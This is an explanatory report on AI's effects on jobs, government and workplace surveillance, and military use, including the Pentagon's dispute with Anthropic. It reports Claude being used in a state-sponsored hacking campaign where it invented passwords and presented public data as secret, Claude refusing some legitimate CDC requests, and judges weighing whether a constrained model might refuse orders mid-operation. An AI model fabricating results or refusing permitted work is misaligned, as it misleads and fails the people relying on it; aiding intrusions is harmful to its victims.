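Employment of young people grew in the less exposed occupations, which include construction and many other kinds of manual work. AI may take longer to replace this work because robots have to be built and repaired, whereas a company needs only computing power to run more copies of a software agent.

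The International Federation of Robotics counted about 542,000 industrial robots installed in 2024. At ten times that rate, it would take manufacturers more than 18 years to make 100 million. If each robot replaced one worker, that would be fewer than 3 per cent of the world's workers. Many of today's robots also do only one job in a fixed place, so replacing that many workers would first require better software.

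The delay could be shorter if robots built other robots. If robot production doubled every year from its 2024 level, the pace Binder estimated for a fully automated economy, it would pass 100 million a year after eight years. But production can't grow that fast until machines can do most of the work in mines, factories and construction, which is the work whose automation is in question. Office work therefore seems likely to change before physical work, perhaps by many years.

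### Forecasts from opposing sides

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. In an American labour force of about 170 million, that would mean at least 17 million people out of work by 2030. The present trend is much slower. Employment of young workers in exposed jobs fell by 11 per cent in 43 months, and at that rate it would be down by about 22 per cent by May 2030. The decline would have to accelerate sharply for Amodei's forecast to come true. It could do so for the reasons given in the animation example, but it had not by June 2026.

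Acemoglu, at the other extreme, forecasts that firms will profitably automate only about 5 per cent of tasks over a decade. Both forecasts could be right for a few years, since those tasks could include a large share of what beginners do.

Forecasters disagree just as strongly about AI research. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. METR's findings at Anthropic led them to conclude that AI was speeding up research five months ahead of the schedule in their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. OpenAI's target for an automated researcher is only slightly later, in March 2028.

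By one definition, AI is a superhuman researcher when a company would rather rely on it and dismiss all its human researchers than have the world's best human team with no AI. In practice, companies can use both. People might still improve the results for some time after AI could beat them on its own, which could give companies a reason to keep employing them.

Eleven days later, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued that the same scenario greatly overstates what AI can do at work. Using data from OpenAI and Google, he calculated that agents complete real tasks 80 per cent of the time when the tasks are about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes long at Google. The task lengths estimated from METR's tests were 33 and 41 times these figures, and those in *AI 2027* were more than 100 times. He also found that the gap was growing.

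Lifland and colleagues look at how fast models improve, mainly at Anthropic, while Naam looks at how long a task an employee can safely hand over at two other companies, so both could be right. Some of the tasks staff hand to agents may be impossible, which weakens Naam's comparison. If 15 per cent are impossible, an agent has to complete 94 per cent of the possible ones to reach 80 per cent overall, a much stricter test than METR's. Naam's choice of an 80 per cent success rate also gives shorter task lengths than 50 per cent would. Since OpenAI's agents finish 46 per cent of tasks that take two to four hours, their 50 per cent horizon is probably around two hours. That is still less than a tenth of 27 hours, so Naam's main point holds, and it helps to explain why employment has changed so little.

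Forecasters have also been wrong about METR's own measure, though it isn't always clear in which direction. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By March a new model had reached roughly 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast already felt much too conservative. The March estimate had a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours, so it was poor grounds for changing a forecast. METR's figure in November was 27 hours, close to the original forecast, though it used a harder set of tasks.

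### Slow adoption or lasting complementarity

Employment has held up so far, as one would expect either if AI will permanently complement most workers or if it will replace them but employers have barely begun to do so. More years of stable employment would favour the first view, but some evidence could distinguish between the two sooner.

The most direct test of replacement is whether a person using AI still does better than AI alone. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small pilot in which people had eight working hours to make a program run faster, with help from either an older or a newer Anthropic model. Those with the newer model matched the others' final result after about 4.4 hours, so they were 1.8 times as fast. This shows that a better model helps people more, but not how much the people contributed. Researchers could measure that by giving the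 newer model the same task without a person, and repeating the test with each new model. If people with AI keep their lead over AI alone, AI is complementing them, but if the lead shrinks towards zero, complementarity was a stage on the way to replacement. In chess, strong players working with computers could beat the best programs until the programs became so good that people had little to add.

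Staffing at AI companies would also be informative, because slow adoption is unlikely to explain their hiring. If Claude comes to lead most of Anthropic's research and the company still wants more researchers for each project, that would be good evidence that AI and human workers will remain complements. Total headcount is less useful, since a fast-growing company may hire more people even while it needs fewer for the same amount of work.

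If firms in the wider economy adopt AI slowly and then use it to replace workers, the effects should eventually reach experienced workers, and occupations where people now mostly work with AI. How often firms hire people with ten years' experience, and what they pay them, would be a better test of this than employment among people aged 26 to 30. There are already hints of an employment gap in that age group, of between 5 and 7 points in the most exposed fifth, depending on which firms the Stanford economists include. But people whom no firm hired at 23 in 2023 were 26 by 2026, so the gap among beginners will move into older age groups even if AI never replaces an experienced worker. If AI continues to complement experienced workers, their hiring and pay should both rise, but if it replaces them, hiring should fall first and the cost of using AI instead should then limit their pay.

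Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't is difficult because early adopters may have been growing faster anyway and, as Restrepo warned, may be taking business from rivals. A more reliable comparison would follow the same firms and their competitors for several years after the firms rebuild their work around AI. If industry-wide employment holds steady at first and then falls the longer firms have used AI, the early stability was due to slow adoption.

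## How far governments and employers use AI to watch people

Economists can follow jobs month by month in payroll records, but no government publishes a monthly count of the people it watches. Researchers often measure surveillance through contracts instead, which show what police forces bought and when. The most careful research on AI and political control uses a large database of these contracts kept by China's finance ministry.

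### Unrest and face recognition in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) examined nearly three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They compared police purchases of face recognition with 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, recorded in a database of news reports. Only about a quarter of these episodes were protests. The rest were demands, such as calls for a change of policy, and threats, such as threats to boycott.

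Police signed more contracts with face-recognition firms after unrest. When a prefecture (a city and its surroundings) had about 18 more episodes of unrest than usual in one quarter, its police signed roughly 0.7 more contracts in the next. The average was 1.7 contracts a quarter.

The result hardly changed when the economists adjusted for local income, population and government revenue. These adjustments matter because a fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for cameras, which could produce the same pattern. Purchases also rose mainly in the quarter after the unrest, and only slightly before it.

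A new police chief might still provoke protests and buy software in the same few months, so the economists used the weather to help separate the effect of unrest from such coincidences. On a day when there is unrest elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether people also gather in a particular prefecture, but it gives the police no other obvious reason to buy face recognition. Unrest predicted in this way led to about 1.3 extra contracts. That figure is uncertain because the method splits the data at random, and the median result from 100 splits was closer to 0.8. Weather alone did not predict purchases, so the test depends on combining it with unrest elsewhere. The test still makes coincidence a much less likely explanation.

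The software's effect on unrest is harder to establish because police buy it where they expect trouble, so places with more of it may have more protests even if it works. The economists therefore compared how much unrest rose in different prefectures when the weather made it more likely. Where police had an average amount of face recognition, such weather was associated with about 17 more episodes of unrest. Where they had one standard deviation more of it, the increase was about 13. Where police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the effect of the weather fell by more than half, but cameras without the software made no clear difference.

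AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect on unrest. This suggests that the reduction in unrest didn't simply come from competent local governments that liked new technology. But the margins of error for police AI and other AI overlap, so the evidence that face recognition suppresses unrest is stronger than the evidence about how much it does so.

Police forces that bought the surveillance software hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of their recruits worked at desks. In this case, surveillance expanded while software replaced some workers, including police.

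### What the contracts did for the firms

The economists also followed firms that won their first police contract just after a period of high unrest. Over two years, these firms produced about 11 more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half. Around five of the extra products were for commercial customers, such as shops, and the rest were for governments or general use.

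Any government contract might have helped these firms as much as a police contract did. The table therefore also compares them with firms that got their first contract from another public body in a place with as much unrest.

| Extra software products after two years | All | Government | Commercial |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a first police contract | 10.7 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Compared with a non-police contract | 9.8 | 2.2 | 5.5 |
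| The same, adjusted for size of firm and contract | 4.0 | −0.1 | 2.0 |

The estimates in the last row are too uncertain to rule out zero. Beraja and colleagues reply that this adjustment removes part of what they want to measure, since a large contract is one way the police help a firm. When they used weather to identify periods of unrest, a smaller commercial effect remained after the adjustment. Police demand probably did lead to more commercial software, but the estimated size of the effect depends a lot on the comparison.

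The economists don't claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI, or that its AI industry grew mainly out of repression. They studied only face recognition, so they can't tell whether the police contracts drew engineers away from medical software or translation. Their data end before ChatGPT's release, so the results may not apply to language models, for which police data are less useful.

### Surveillance exports

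Some of this software is sold abroad. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) found 1,636 export deals between 2008 and 2021, mostly through company announcements and news reports. China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, while the United States had 215.

Strong democracies made an average of 2.4 deals each with American firms, three times as many as autocracies and weak democracies did. They made fewer deals with Chinese firms than autocracies and weak democracies did, averaging 1.6 compared with 2.2. Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest. They did not buy more of other advanced Chinese technology in those years, so a general increase in trade with China is an unlikely explanation.

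These purchases coincided with a decline in the buyers' political institutions, but the software may not have caused it, since a government already dismantling its courts might also buy cameras. Counting deals also gives a system for one airport the same weight as one for a whole capital. Strong democracies made more surveillance deals in total than other countries, 18 each compared with 8.5, so dictators are not the only buyers.

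### Language models in Chinese policing and censorship

Police can use face recognition to identify people who were at a protest. Language models can also help them decide what to do with that information by combining camera alerts, messages and case files. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes how Chinese authorities are trying to do this.

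The Pudong district of Shanghai has a "City Brain" that was connected to at least 290,000 cameras by 2021. It monitors rubbish and illegal parking as well as threats to public order. The Chinese technology company Baidu won a contract to provide one town in the district with software that detects badly parked cars and raises an alarm when a crowd gathers. Hangzhou added the language model DeepSeek-R1 to a similar system in February 2025 to help process its data. A county police force in Gansu wrote that its DeepSeek system could analyse suspects' movements.

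Newer systems also make old cameras more useful. A Financial Times investigation, summarised by AI Directory, found that local governments were buying software that lets police search video by typing a description. Previously, an officer looking for a man with a red umbrella might have had to watch hours of footage.

Shanghai's prosecutors also use an AI system that can assess how dangerous a suspect is and advise on arrest. Two academics with inside access found that it used more than 50 factors, including the suspect's job, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants its recommendation, but not how it worked or how accurate it was. In a newer system that uses language models, prosecutors must justify being more lenient than the model recommends. They may find it easier to agree with the model in a country where courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024.

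Police forces and software companies both have reasons to exaggerate, as Ryan and colleagues acknowledge, and some of these abilities may exist only in advertisements. A procurement notice is good evidence of what officials want, but it doesn't show that the system works or that anybody uses it. In *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, Mei (2026) regards AI as a workaround for a security bureaucracy that Xi Jinping has not managed to unify, and thinks it may create new weaknesses.

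Censorship is easier to confirm because the companies that do it advertise for staff. AI now does much of the censoring and can flag and delete a post within seconds. But more than 100 job advertisements show that companies still hire people for the political and cultural judgement that the software lacks.

The most direct evidence of language models doing police work comes from the American company Anthropic, whose *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), a single Chinese religious-affairs intelligence office had replaced "many teams of analysts", and its AI assistant produced thousands of investigations a month. If each investigation had taken an analyst one working day, 3,000 a month would have required about 140 analysts. Chinese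 officials also used Claude to judge how politically sensitive people's posts were and to pick out possible targets for "control".

These cases cover only what Anthropic caught, so they can't show how common the practice is. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) also describes the link to the Chinese state as suspected rather than proved. Still, they show that a government can automate spying with a general assistant built for office work, without a specialised product.

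Surveillance is probably harshest in China's border regions. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) reports on research by the Center for Advanced Defense Studies, which searched more than 340,000 procurement records, not all of them for surveillance, from Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. It found the term "Identification of Non-Han Persons Including an Independent Alarm". Foreign companies sell there too, and a subsidiary of the French firm Thales earned more than $10 million from fingerprint and palm-print systems for the Hong Kong police.

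### Immigration and police systems in democracies

Democracies buy similar tools, but their courts and newspapers can do more to expose mistakes. In April 2025 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people, agreed to pay Palantir about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system that helps officials choose whom to deport and track who has left the country.

ICE officers also use Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares a person's face with government photographs. In a January 2026 lawsuit, Illinois and Chicago alleged that federal officers had used it more than 100,000 times. The news site 404 Media reported that the app gave two different wrong names for one detained woman. Officers could correct such errors by checking other documents, but Bennie Thompson, a Democratic congressman, said ICE had told lawmakers that a match was "definitive" and that officers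 could disregard even a birth certificate.

The error rate of face recognition depends on how the police use it. London's Metropolitan Police places cameras in busy streets and compares passers-by with a list of wanted people. The force reports that in the year to September 2025 it scanned about 3.1 million faces and received 2,077 alerts, 10 of them false. That is one false alert for every 310,000 faces scanned, or about one in every 200 alerts. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were black, a troubling pattern even though the number is small.

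American detectives more often start with a picture of an unknown suspect and search a large database for similar faces. If the software wrongly matches one pair of faces in a million, comparing one picture with 1,000 wanted people will almost never produce a false match, but comparing it with 10 million driving licences will produce about ten. The culprit may not be in the database, in which case the closest match is an innocent person who looks like him. A witness shown that person's photograph among a few others may well pick it out because of the resemblance.

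Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a face-recognition search, and held him for about 30 hours for a theft he did not commit. Under a 2024 settlement, they may no longer arrest anyone based only on a face-recognition match, or on a lineup that relies only on such a match. By January 2025 the Washington Post had found at least eight Americans whom police had wrongly arrested after a match. The true number is probably higher, since police don't always tell defendants that they used the software.

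Courts have restricted these systems without banning them. In 2020 the English Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that a defendant was entitled to details of the software that had identified him, details that defendants in Shanghai don't get.

### The European Union's bans and exceptions

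The European Union has gone further than most democracies. Since February 2025 its AI Act has banned several kinds of surveillance, including:

- building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet or security cameras
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their personality or profile
- inferring emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons
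- using biometric data to deduce someone's race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation

The Act also bans police from using live face recognition in public places, but with large exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of kidnapping or trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to look for suspects in certain serious crimes. The country must first pass a law allowing these uses, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve each one beforehand.

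The Act does not ban searching recorded video, although other rules apply. If police film a demonstration and identify a murder suspect in the recording the next day, the ban on live recognition does not apply. The Act also exempts systems used only for national security or military purposes. It therefore rules out constant, live identification for ordinary policing in Europe, but leaves the security services largely free to build what they want.

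The EU AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work would prohibit call-centre software that judges whether a worker sounds bored, but not a camera that wakes a tired lorry driver, because the Act doesn't treat tiredness as an emotion. The Act classes other AI that evaluates workers as "high-risk", so employers must keep records and have a person oversee it. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay them by up to 16 months.

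### Monitoring at work

Employers monitor far more people than are ever likely to be arrested because of a camera. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre surveyed about 70,000 workers across the EU in 2024 and 2025. About 37 per cent said their employer used digital tools to monitor their working hours, and 36 per cent said their employer used them to monitor when they arrived and left.

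Most of this monitoring doesn't require AI. An electronic door lock that records when employees arrive does the same job as a punch clock. AI becomes important when an employer wants to interpret what it has recorded, for example to score how salespeople speak to customers on the phone or to predict who will resign.

A 2025 OECD survey of more than 6,000 managers comes closer to measuring this. About 90 per cent of the American managers said their firm used at least one kind of software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79 per cent in four European countries and 40 per cent in Japan. But firms counted even if they used only one such tool, and many of these tools follow simple rules rather than using AI. Neither survey shows how many workers have an AI system analysing what they do, so claims that most workers are under AI surveillance go beyond the evidence.

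Ravid and colleagues (2023) combined 94 samples covering about 23,000 people and found practically no relationship between electronic monitoring and performance. Monitored workers were slightly more stressed, but monitoring accounted for only about 1 per cent of the differences in stress between people (a correlation of 0.11). A 2023 survey by the American Psychological Association found a larger gap, with 56 per cent of monitored workers saying they felt tense or stressed at work, compared with 40 per cent of others. Some of that gap may exist because employers monitor jobs that are already stressful.

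Monitoring sometimes produces large gains, even if its average effect is zero. Pierce, Snow and McAfee studied 392 American restaurants that used software to flag suspicious transactions, such as a waiter cancelling a bill after the customer had paid cash. Theft fell, and revenue rose by about 7 per cent, far more than the savings from reduced theft. Waiters who could no longer steal seem to have worked harder for tips. The software detected a specific problem that managers couldn't easily see, whereas an employer who counts an accountant's keystrokes learns little about whether the accounts are right.

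There is much less evidence about pay. The wage model of the night guard predicts that better monitoring lets employers pay less, and AI managers did pay people less in the experiment. But when Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer gave Kenyan minibus owners tracking devices, the owners changed drivers' contracts to encourage safer driving, profits rose, and the drivers seem to have benefited too. The trackers recorded location and driving but didn't use the kind of AI that judges a person's tone of voice. Researchers still need to test such AI in ordinary jobs over several years and measure its effects, including on pay.

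### Whether surveillance still steers AI

Commercial customers now pay for most AI development, so police forces have less influence over general models than they had over Chinese face recognition. Hangzhou, for example, added DeepSeek's model to a surveillance system after the company had released it to the public, so the police benefited from commercial development they hadn't directed.

Surveillance does seem to influence some smaller branches of AI development. Companies have little commercial reason to build sophisticated models for Uyghur or Tibetan, which have relatively few speakers. Ryan and colleagues found that the Chinese state is paying for such models with the stated aim of monitoring communication in those languages. The same models could later translate medical advice, but they might not exist without the demand for surveillance.

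A government can also influence AI without buying any. A Chinese standard from 2025 requires companies to exclude any source of training data that is more than 5 per cent "illegal or undesirable", and to test their models on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 types of risk, some of them political. The standard affects the chatbot a student uses for homework, even if its maker has never sold anything to the police. These rules are censorship rather than surveillance, but they have also created a market in which Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell monitoring tools to smaller companies.

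The best way to test for wider influence would be to repeat the *AI-tocracy* research with companies that build language models. Researchers could compare companies whose first government contract came from the police with similar companies that won an equally large contract from a hospital. If the police suppliers went on to make more commercial tools for searching video or profiling people than the hospital suppliers did, surveillance work would be influencing what companies develop. If both groups made much the same products, the contracts would only be providing money.

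It would also help to know whether police ordered a new ability before or after it was developed. If laboratories hired researchers and collected data for a surveillance customer before any commercial customer wanted the result, that would be strong evidence that surveillance buyers influence what laboratories develop. Companies that turn down such customers offer another comparison. Anthropic, for example, refuses to permit mass surveillance. If its next models differ from those of less selective rivals only in their permitted uses, surveillance buyers probably have little influence over what general models can do.

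## How armed forces use AI, and who sets the limits

By February 2026 the Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI across the US military. The figure comes from *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026 by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The count doesn't show what soldiers mostly use AI for, because a program that drafts letters and one that finds targets each count as one use. Individual cases are more informative, although armies keep many of the details secret.

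### Office work

Since December 2025 the Pentagon has offered AI tools to all six armed services through a platform called GenAI.mil. Google's Gemini was among the first tools available. *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, as saying AI could draft in five hours a report that would otherwise take staff 200 hours. Michael champions the project, and his estimate is not a measurement. Mistakes could matter even in this kind of work, because Congress relies on such reports to check what the Pentagon is doing.

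The Pentagon also plans to use AI to decide which information is secret. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes an October memo that ordered a small trial within six months. Hundreds of designated officials now make these decisions. If the trial succeeds, an Air Force system called ACME will become the single reference for all of them.

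The military has a backlog of roughly 140 million pages on paper. Reading them at a page a minute for 2,000 hours a year would take one person almost 1,200 years, so the case for automation is strong. But software that misjudged one page in 1,000 would get 140,000 pages wrong. Officials also make many mistakes, and often classify too much. Josh Wallin, a researcher at a defence think tank, told Lawrence that AI could reduce such errors but might also spread new ones faster. An enemy could also piece together a secret from documents that are harmless on their own.

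### Finding objects in images

Maven, the programme Google left in 2018, identifies objects in images and video. According to GAO, it helps commanders locate things and directs analysts to unusual activity almost as it happens. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that American forces had used it to help find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. People checked its suggestions and decided what to attack.

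Bloomberg also reported that soldiers in one army corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and under 30 per cent in snow. The software has probably improved since then, but even the older version could have been worth using. If analysts have time to look at only a tenth of the images, they find 84 per cent of the tanks in that tenth, or about 8 per cent of all the tanks. Software that looks at every image finds about 60 per cent. It also flags things that aren't tanks, so a person still has to check its results.

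### Choosing whom to attack in Gaza

Using AI to help select targets is harder to defend when a mistake means attacking the wrong person. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said a system called Lavender had scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants, and had at one stage marked as many as 37,000. The number depended on how high a score commanders required.

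The officers said people still approved each target but often spent only about 20 seconds on it, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, one officer could approve all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or five working weeks, while spending an hour on each would take more than 18 years.

The officers said an earlier check of a sample had found that Lavender was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. If that rate held for everyone it marked, 3,700 people would have been on the list by mistake, though the army did not attack everyone on it. The Israeli army disputes this account. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

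If the officers are right, much of the harm came from rules that people set. They said commanders had allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians in order to kill one junior militant. A perfectly accurate target list would not have saved those civilians, but a long list made it possible to apply the rule far more often.

### Hacking

Armed forces publish very little about how they use AI to break into computers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for American national security agencies allowed offensive cyber operations. However, how the agencies used Claude is not public.

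In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its AI model Claude for espionage, attacking about 30 organisations and succeeding in a few cases. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, including finding weaknesses and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each attack. Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret, so the hackers had to check its results. These figures come from Anthropic itself, and outsiders can't easily confirm them.

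### Drones that steer themselves in Ukraine

Russian jamming often cuts the radio link between a Ukrainian drone and its pilot, so some drones carry software for the last part of the flight. Once the pilot picks a target on a screen, the drone keeps steering towards it even if the signal fails.

In a 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, Kateryna Bondar put drones' success rate in hitting their targets at 10 to 20 per cent under manual control and 70 to 80 per cent with this kind of software. At the midpoints of those ranges, 15 and 75 per cent, an army would need on average about seven drones per hit under manual control and about 1.3 with the software.

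A drone like this isn't an autonomous weapon, because a person selects the target. Having software select it may be a small step, since software that can follow a lorry can often recognise one. The study's figures measure how often drones hit the target the pilot chose, so they can't show how often software selecting targets would pick a civilian vehicle.

### How much of this replaces people

Much of this military AI does work that clerks, analysts and drone crews used to do, so it substitutes for labour. Researchers at Georgetown University reported that an American army corps using Maven in exercises matched the output of a targeting staff from the Iraq war with about a hundredth of the people. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that software called Swarmer let three Ukrainians run an attack with several drones that would otherwise take nine people.

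| Work | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a report to Congress | 200 hours | 5 hours |
| Running a targeting staff | about 2,000 people | about 20 people |
| Attacking with a small group of drones | 9 people | 3 people |

All three figures come from people who use or promote the systems, and an exercise is much easier than a war. The savings could still be large enough to affect how many soldiers an army needs. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* examines how AI could affect the size and composition of the American armed forces.

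But armies don't necessarily employ fewer people as a result. Ukraine is short of soldiers, so a crew member whom software replaces can do another job. An army can also use the time saved to attack more targets, whereas a factory that makes more than its customers want lays off workers. If software cuts the work per target by 99 per cent and commanders choose 100 times as many targets, they need as many analysts as before. Something like this may have happened in Israel. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of Israel's armed forces, said they used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that with AI they produced 100 a day in the 2021 war.

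### Who checks the Pentagon's AI

The Pentagon's Responsible AI programme is meant to make sure that its AI systems are safe and lawful. GAO found that the office in charge had trouble with staffing and with coordinating the rest of the military. As of February 2026, the office had filled three of its 10 authorised positions (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). Even 10 people could not examine 378 uses closely, and the Pentagon leaves most of that work to the services that run the systems.

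Those services were supposed to share problems and solutions through a council. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) quotes GAO's finding that the council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, because officials had other priorities, including work on generative AI. Four parts of the Pentagon told GAO they had run into problems in this period that the council could have helped with. The council has met since then but still has no charter defining its members' responsibilities.

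GAO also asked 10 parts of the Pentagon about one AI system each. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, four said that none of the requirements for their system matched the Responsible AI principles, and three weren't sure whether anyone would continuously monitor its output. Ten systems are too few to represent all 378. Gaps in oversight make failures harder to notice, though they don't prove that a system has failed.

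The Pentagon accepted both of GAO's recommendations, to define the council's role and to deal with the staff shortage. But its leaders have other priorities. In August 2025 they moved the AI office down a level, so its head no longer reports to the deputy secretary of defence. A January 2026 strategy called for an "AI first" fighting force and redefined Responsible AI to include using models whose suppliers don't restrict lawful military use.

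### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

When the strategy came out, the Pentagon was already in dispute with Anthropic over such restrictions. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and by January 2026 the company's terms let them use it for hacking and for analysing foreign intelligence. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its contracts ruled out only a few uses, including mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

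In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil and asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put similar wording into every AI contract.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he praised Claude and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to provide Claude without the limits.

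Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving agencies that relied on them up to six months to do so. Hegseth announced that companies that did business with the military could not do any business with Anthropic. He made the designation formal on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March Michael, who had been negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

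The armed forces could not stop using Claude immediately. The Washington Post reported that month that they were using Maven, which had Claude built into it, to help select targets in the war with Iran.

### Whether a supplier should be able to say no

The government's main argument is that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how the military fights, and that a company's contract terms shouldn't give it a veto. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, makes a moderate version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He writes that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that the military faces too much uncertainty if a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

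Anthropic replied that the military makes military decisions, and that the company had never objected to a particular operation. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It excluded autonomous weapons because it thought Claude was not reliable enough for them, and a mistake could kill people. It excluded surveillance because, it argued, the law had not caught up with AI. Officials can often lawfully collect scattered facts about someone, and AI could combine such facts about millions of people in a way lawmakers never considered.

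The second reason is that a limit of "all lawful uses" is only as good as the law, and Congress may take years to respond to a new technology. But if companies fill gaps in the law, unelected people decide what the government may do, and another company might fill the same gap in a much worse way.

Another dispute was whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael warned that the company might disable the model or change its behaviour. The evidence in the California case did not support this. Anthropic can't see the military's requests, and it can't alter or shut down a model after handing it over, so it could enforce the exclusions only through the contract.

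Michael had better grounds for worrying that Claude's training might make it refuse an order. In 2025 the commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention before Anthropic fixed the problem. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, which should catch many such refusals, but probably not all. The same is true of other companies' models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than they were.

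Michael also said that Anthropic had wanted officials to call it for permission if they needed an exception in an emergency. If so, his fear of a veto had some basis, though an exception would have loosened the limits.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued twice because Hegseth had used two laws, and challenges under each law go to a different court. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin issued a temporary injunction on 26 March that blocked the designation under one law and Trump's ban. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the company's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising the government, and had given it no chance to respond first. She said the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not impose much wider penalties on a critic.

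The second case went to a federal appeals court in Washington, which in April refused to suspend the designation under the other law. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court reasoned that the danger of judges managing military purchases during a war outweighed one company's financial losses. On 25 September, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the possibility that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an operation to fail.

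Part of the disagreement comes from the wording of the laws. The law at issue in the San Francisco case covers sabotage by "an adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". The Washington majority decided that a supplier can be a risk without a bad motive. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that this treats an openly stated contract term like a hidden attack. Judge Karen Henderson dissented on similar grounds, arguing that Congress wrote the law to stop people who deceive the government.

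But wording doesn't fully explain why the rulings differed. The majority in Washington also rejected the retaliation claim, which Lin had accepted on much the same facts. The majority deferred more to the Pentagon on national security, while Lin gave more weight to what officials had done, such as continuing to negotiate with a supposed saboteur and, later, discussing work with its newest model.

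Both rulings still stood in late November, so other agencies could use Claude and military contractors could do business with Anthropic, but the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. They had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that they would probably agree to rehear it. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive.

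### What other AI companies accepted

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban, as Huamani (2026) notes in *Judge*. OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. It said it had kept limits much like Anthropic's, but the contract language it published tied them largely to existing rules. The Pentagon could not use OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons where the law or the Pentagon's own policy required human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against deliberate surveillance of Americans. Amodei, a competitor, dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff.

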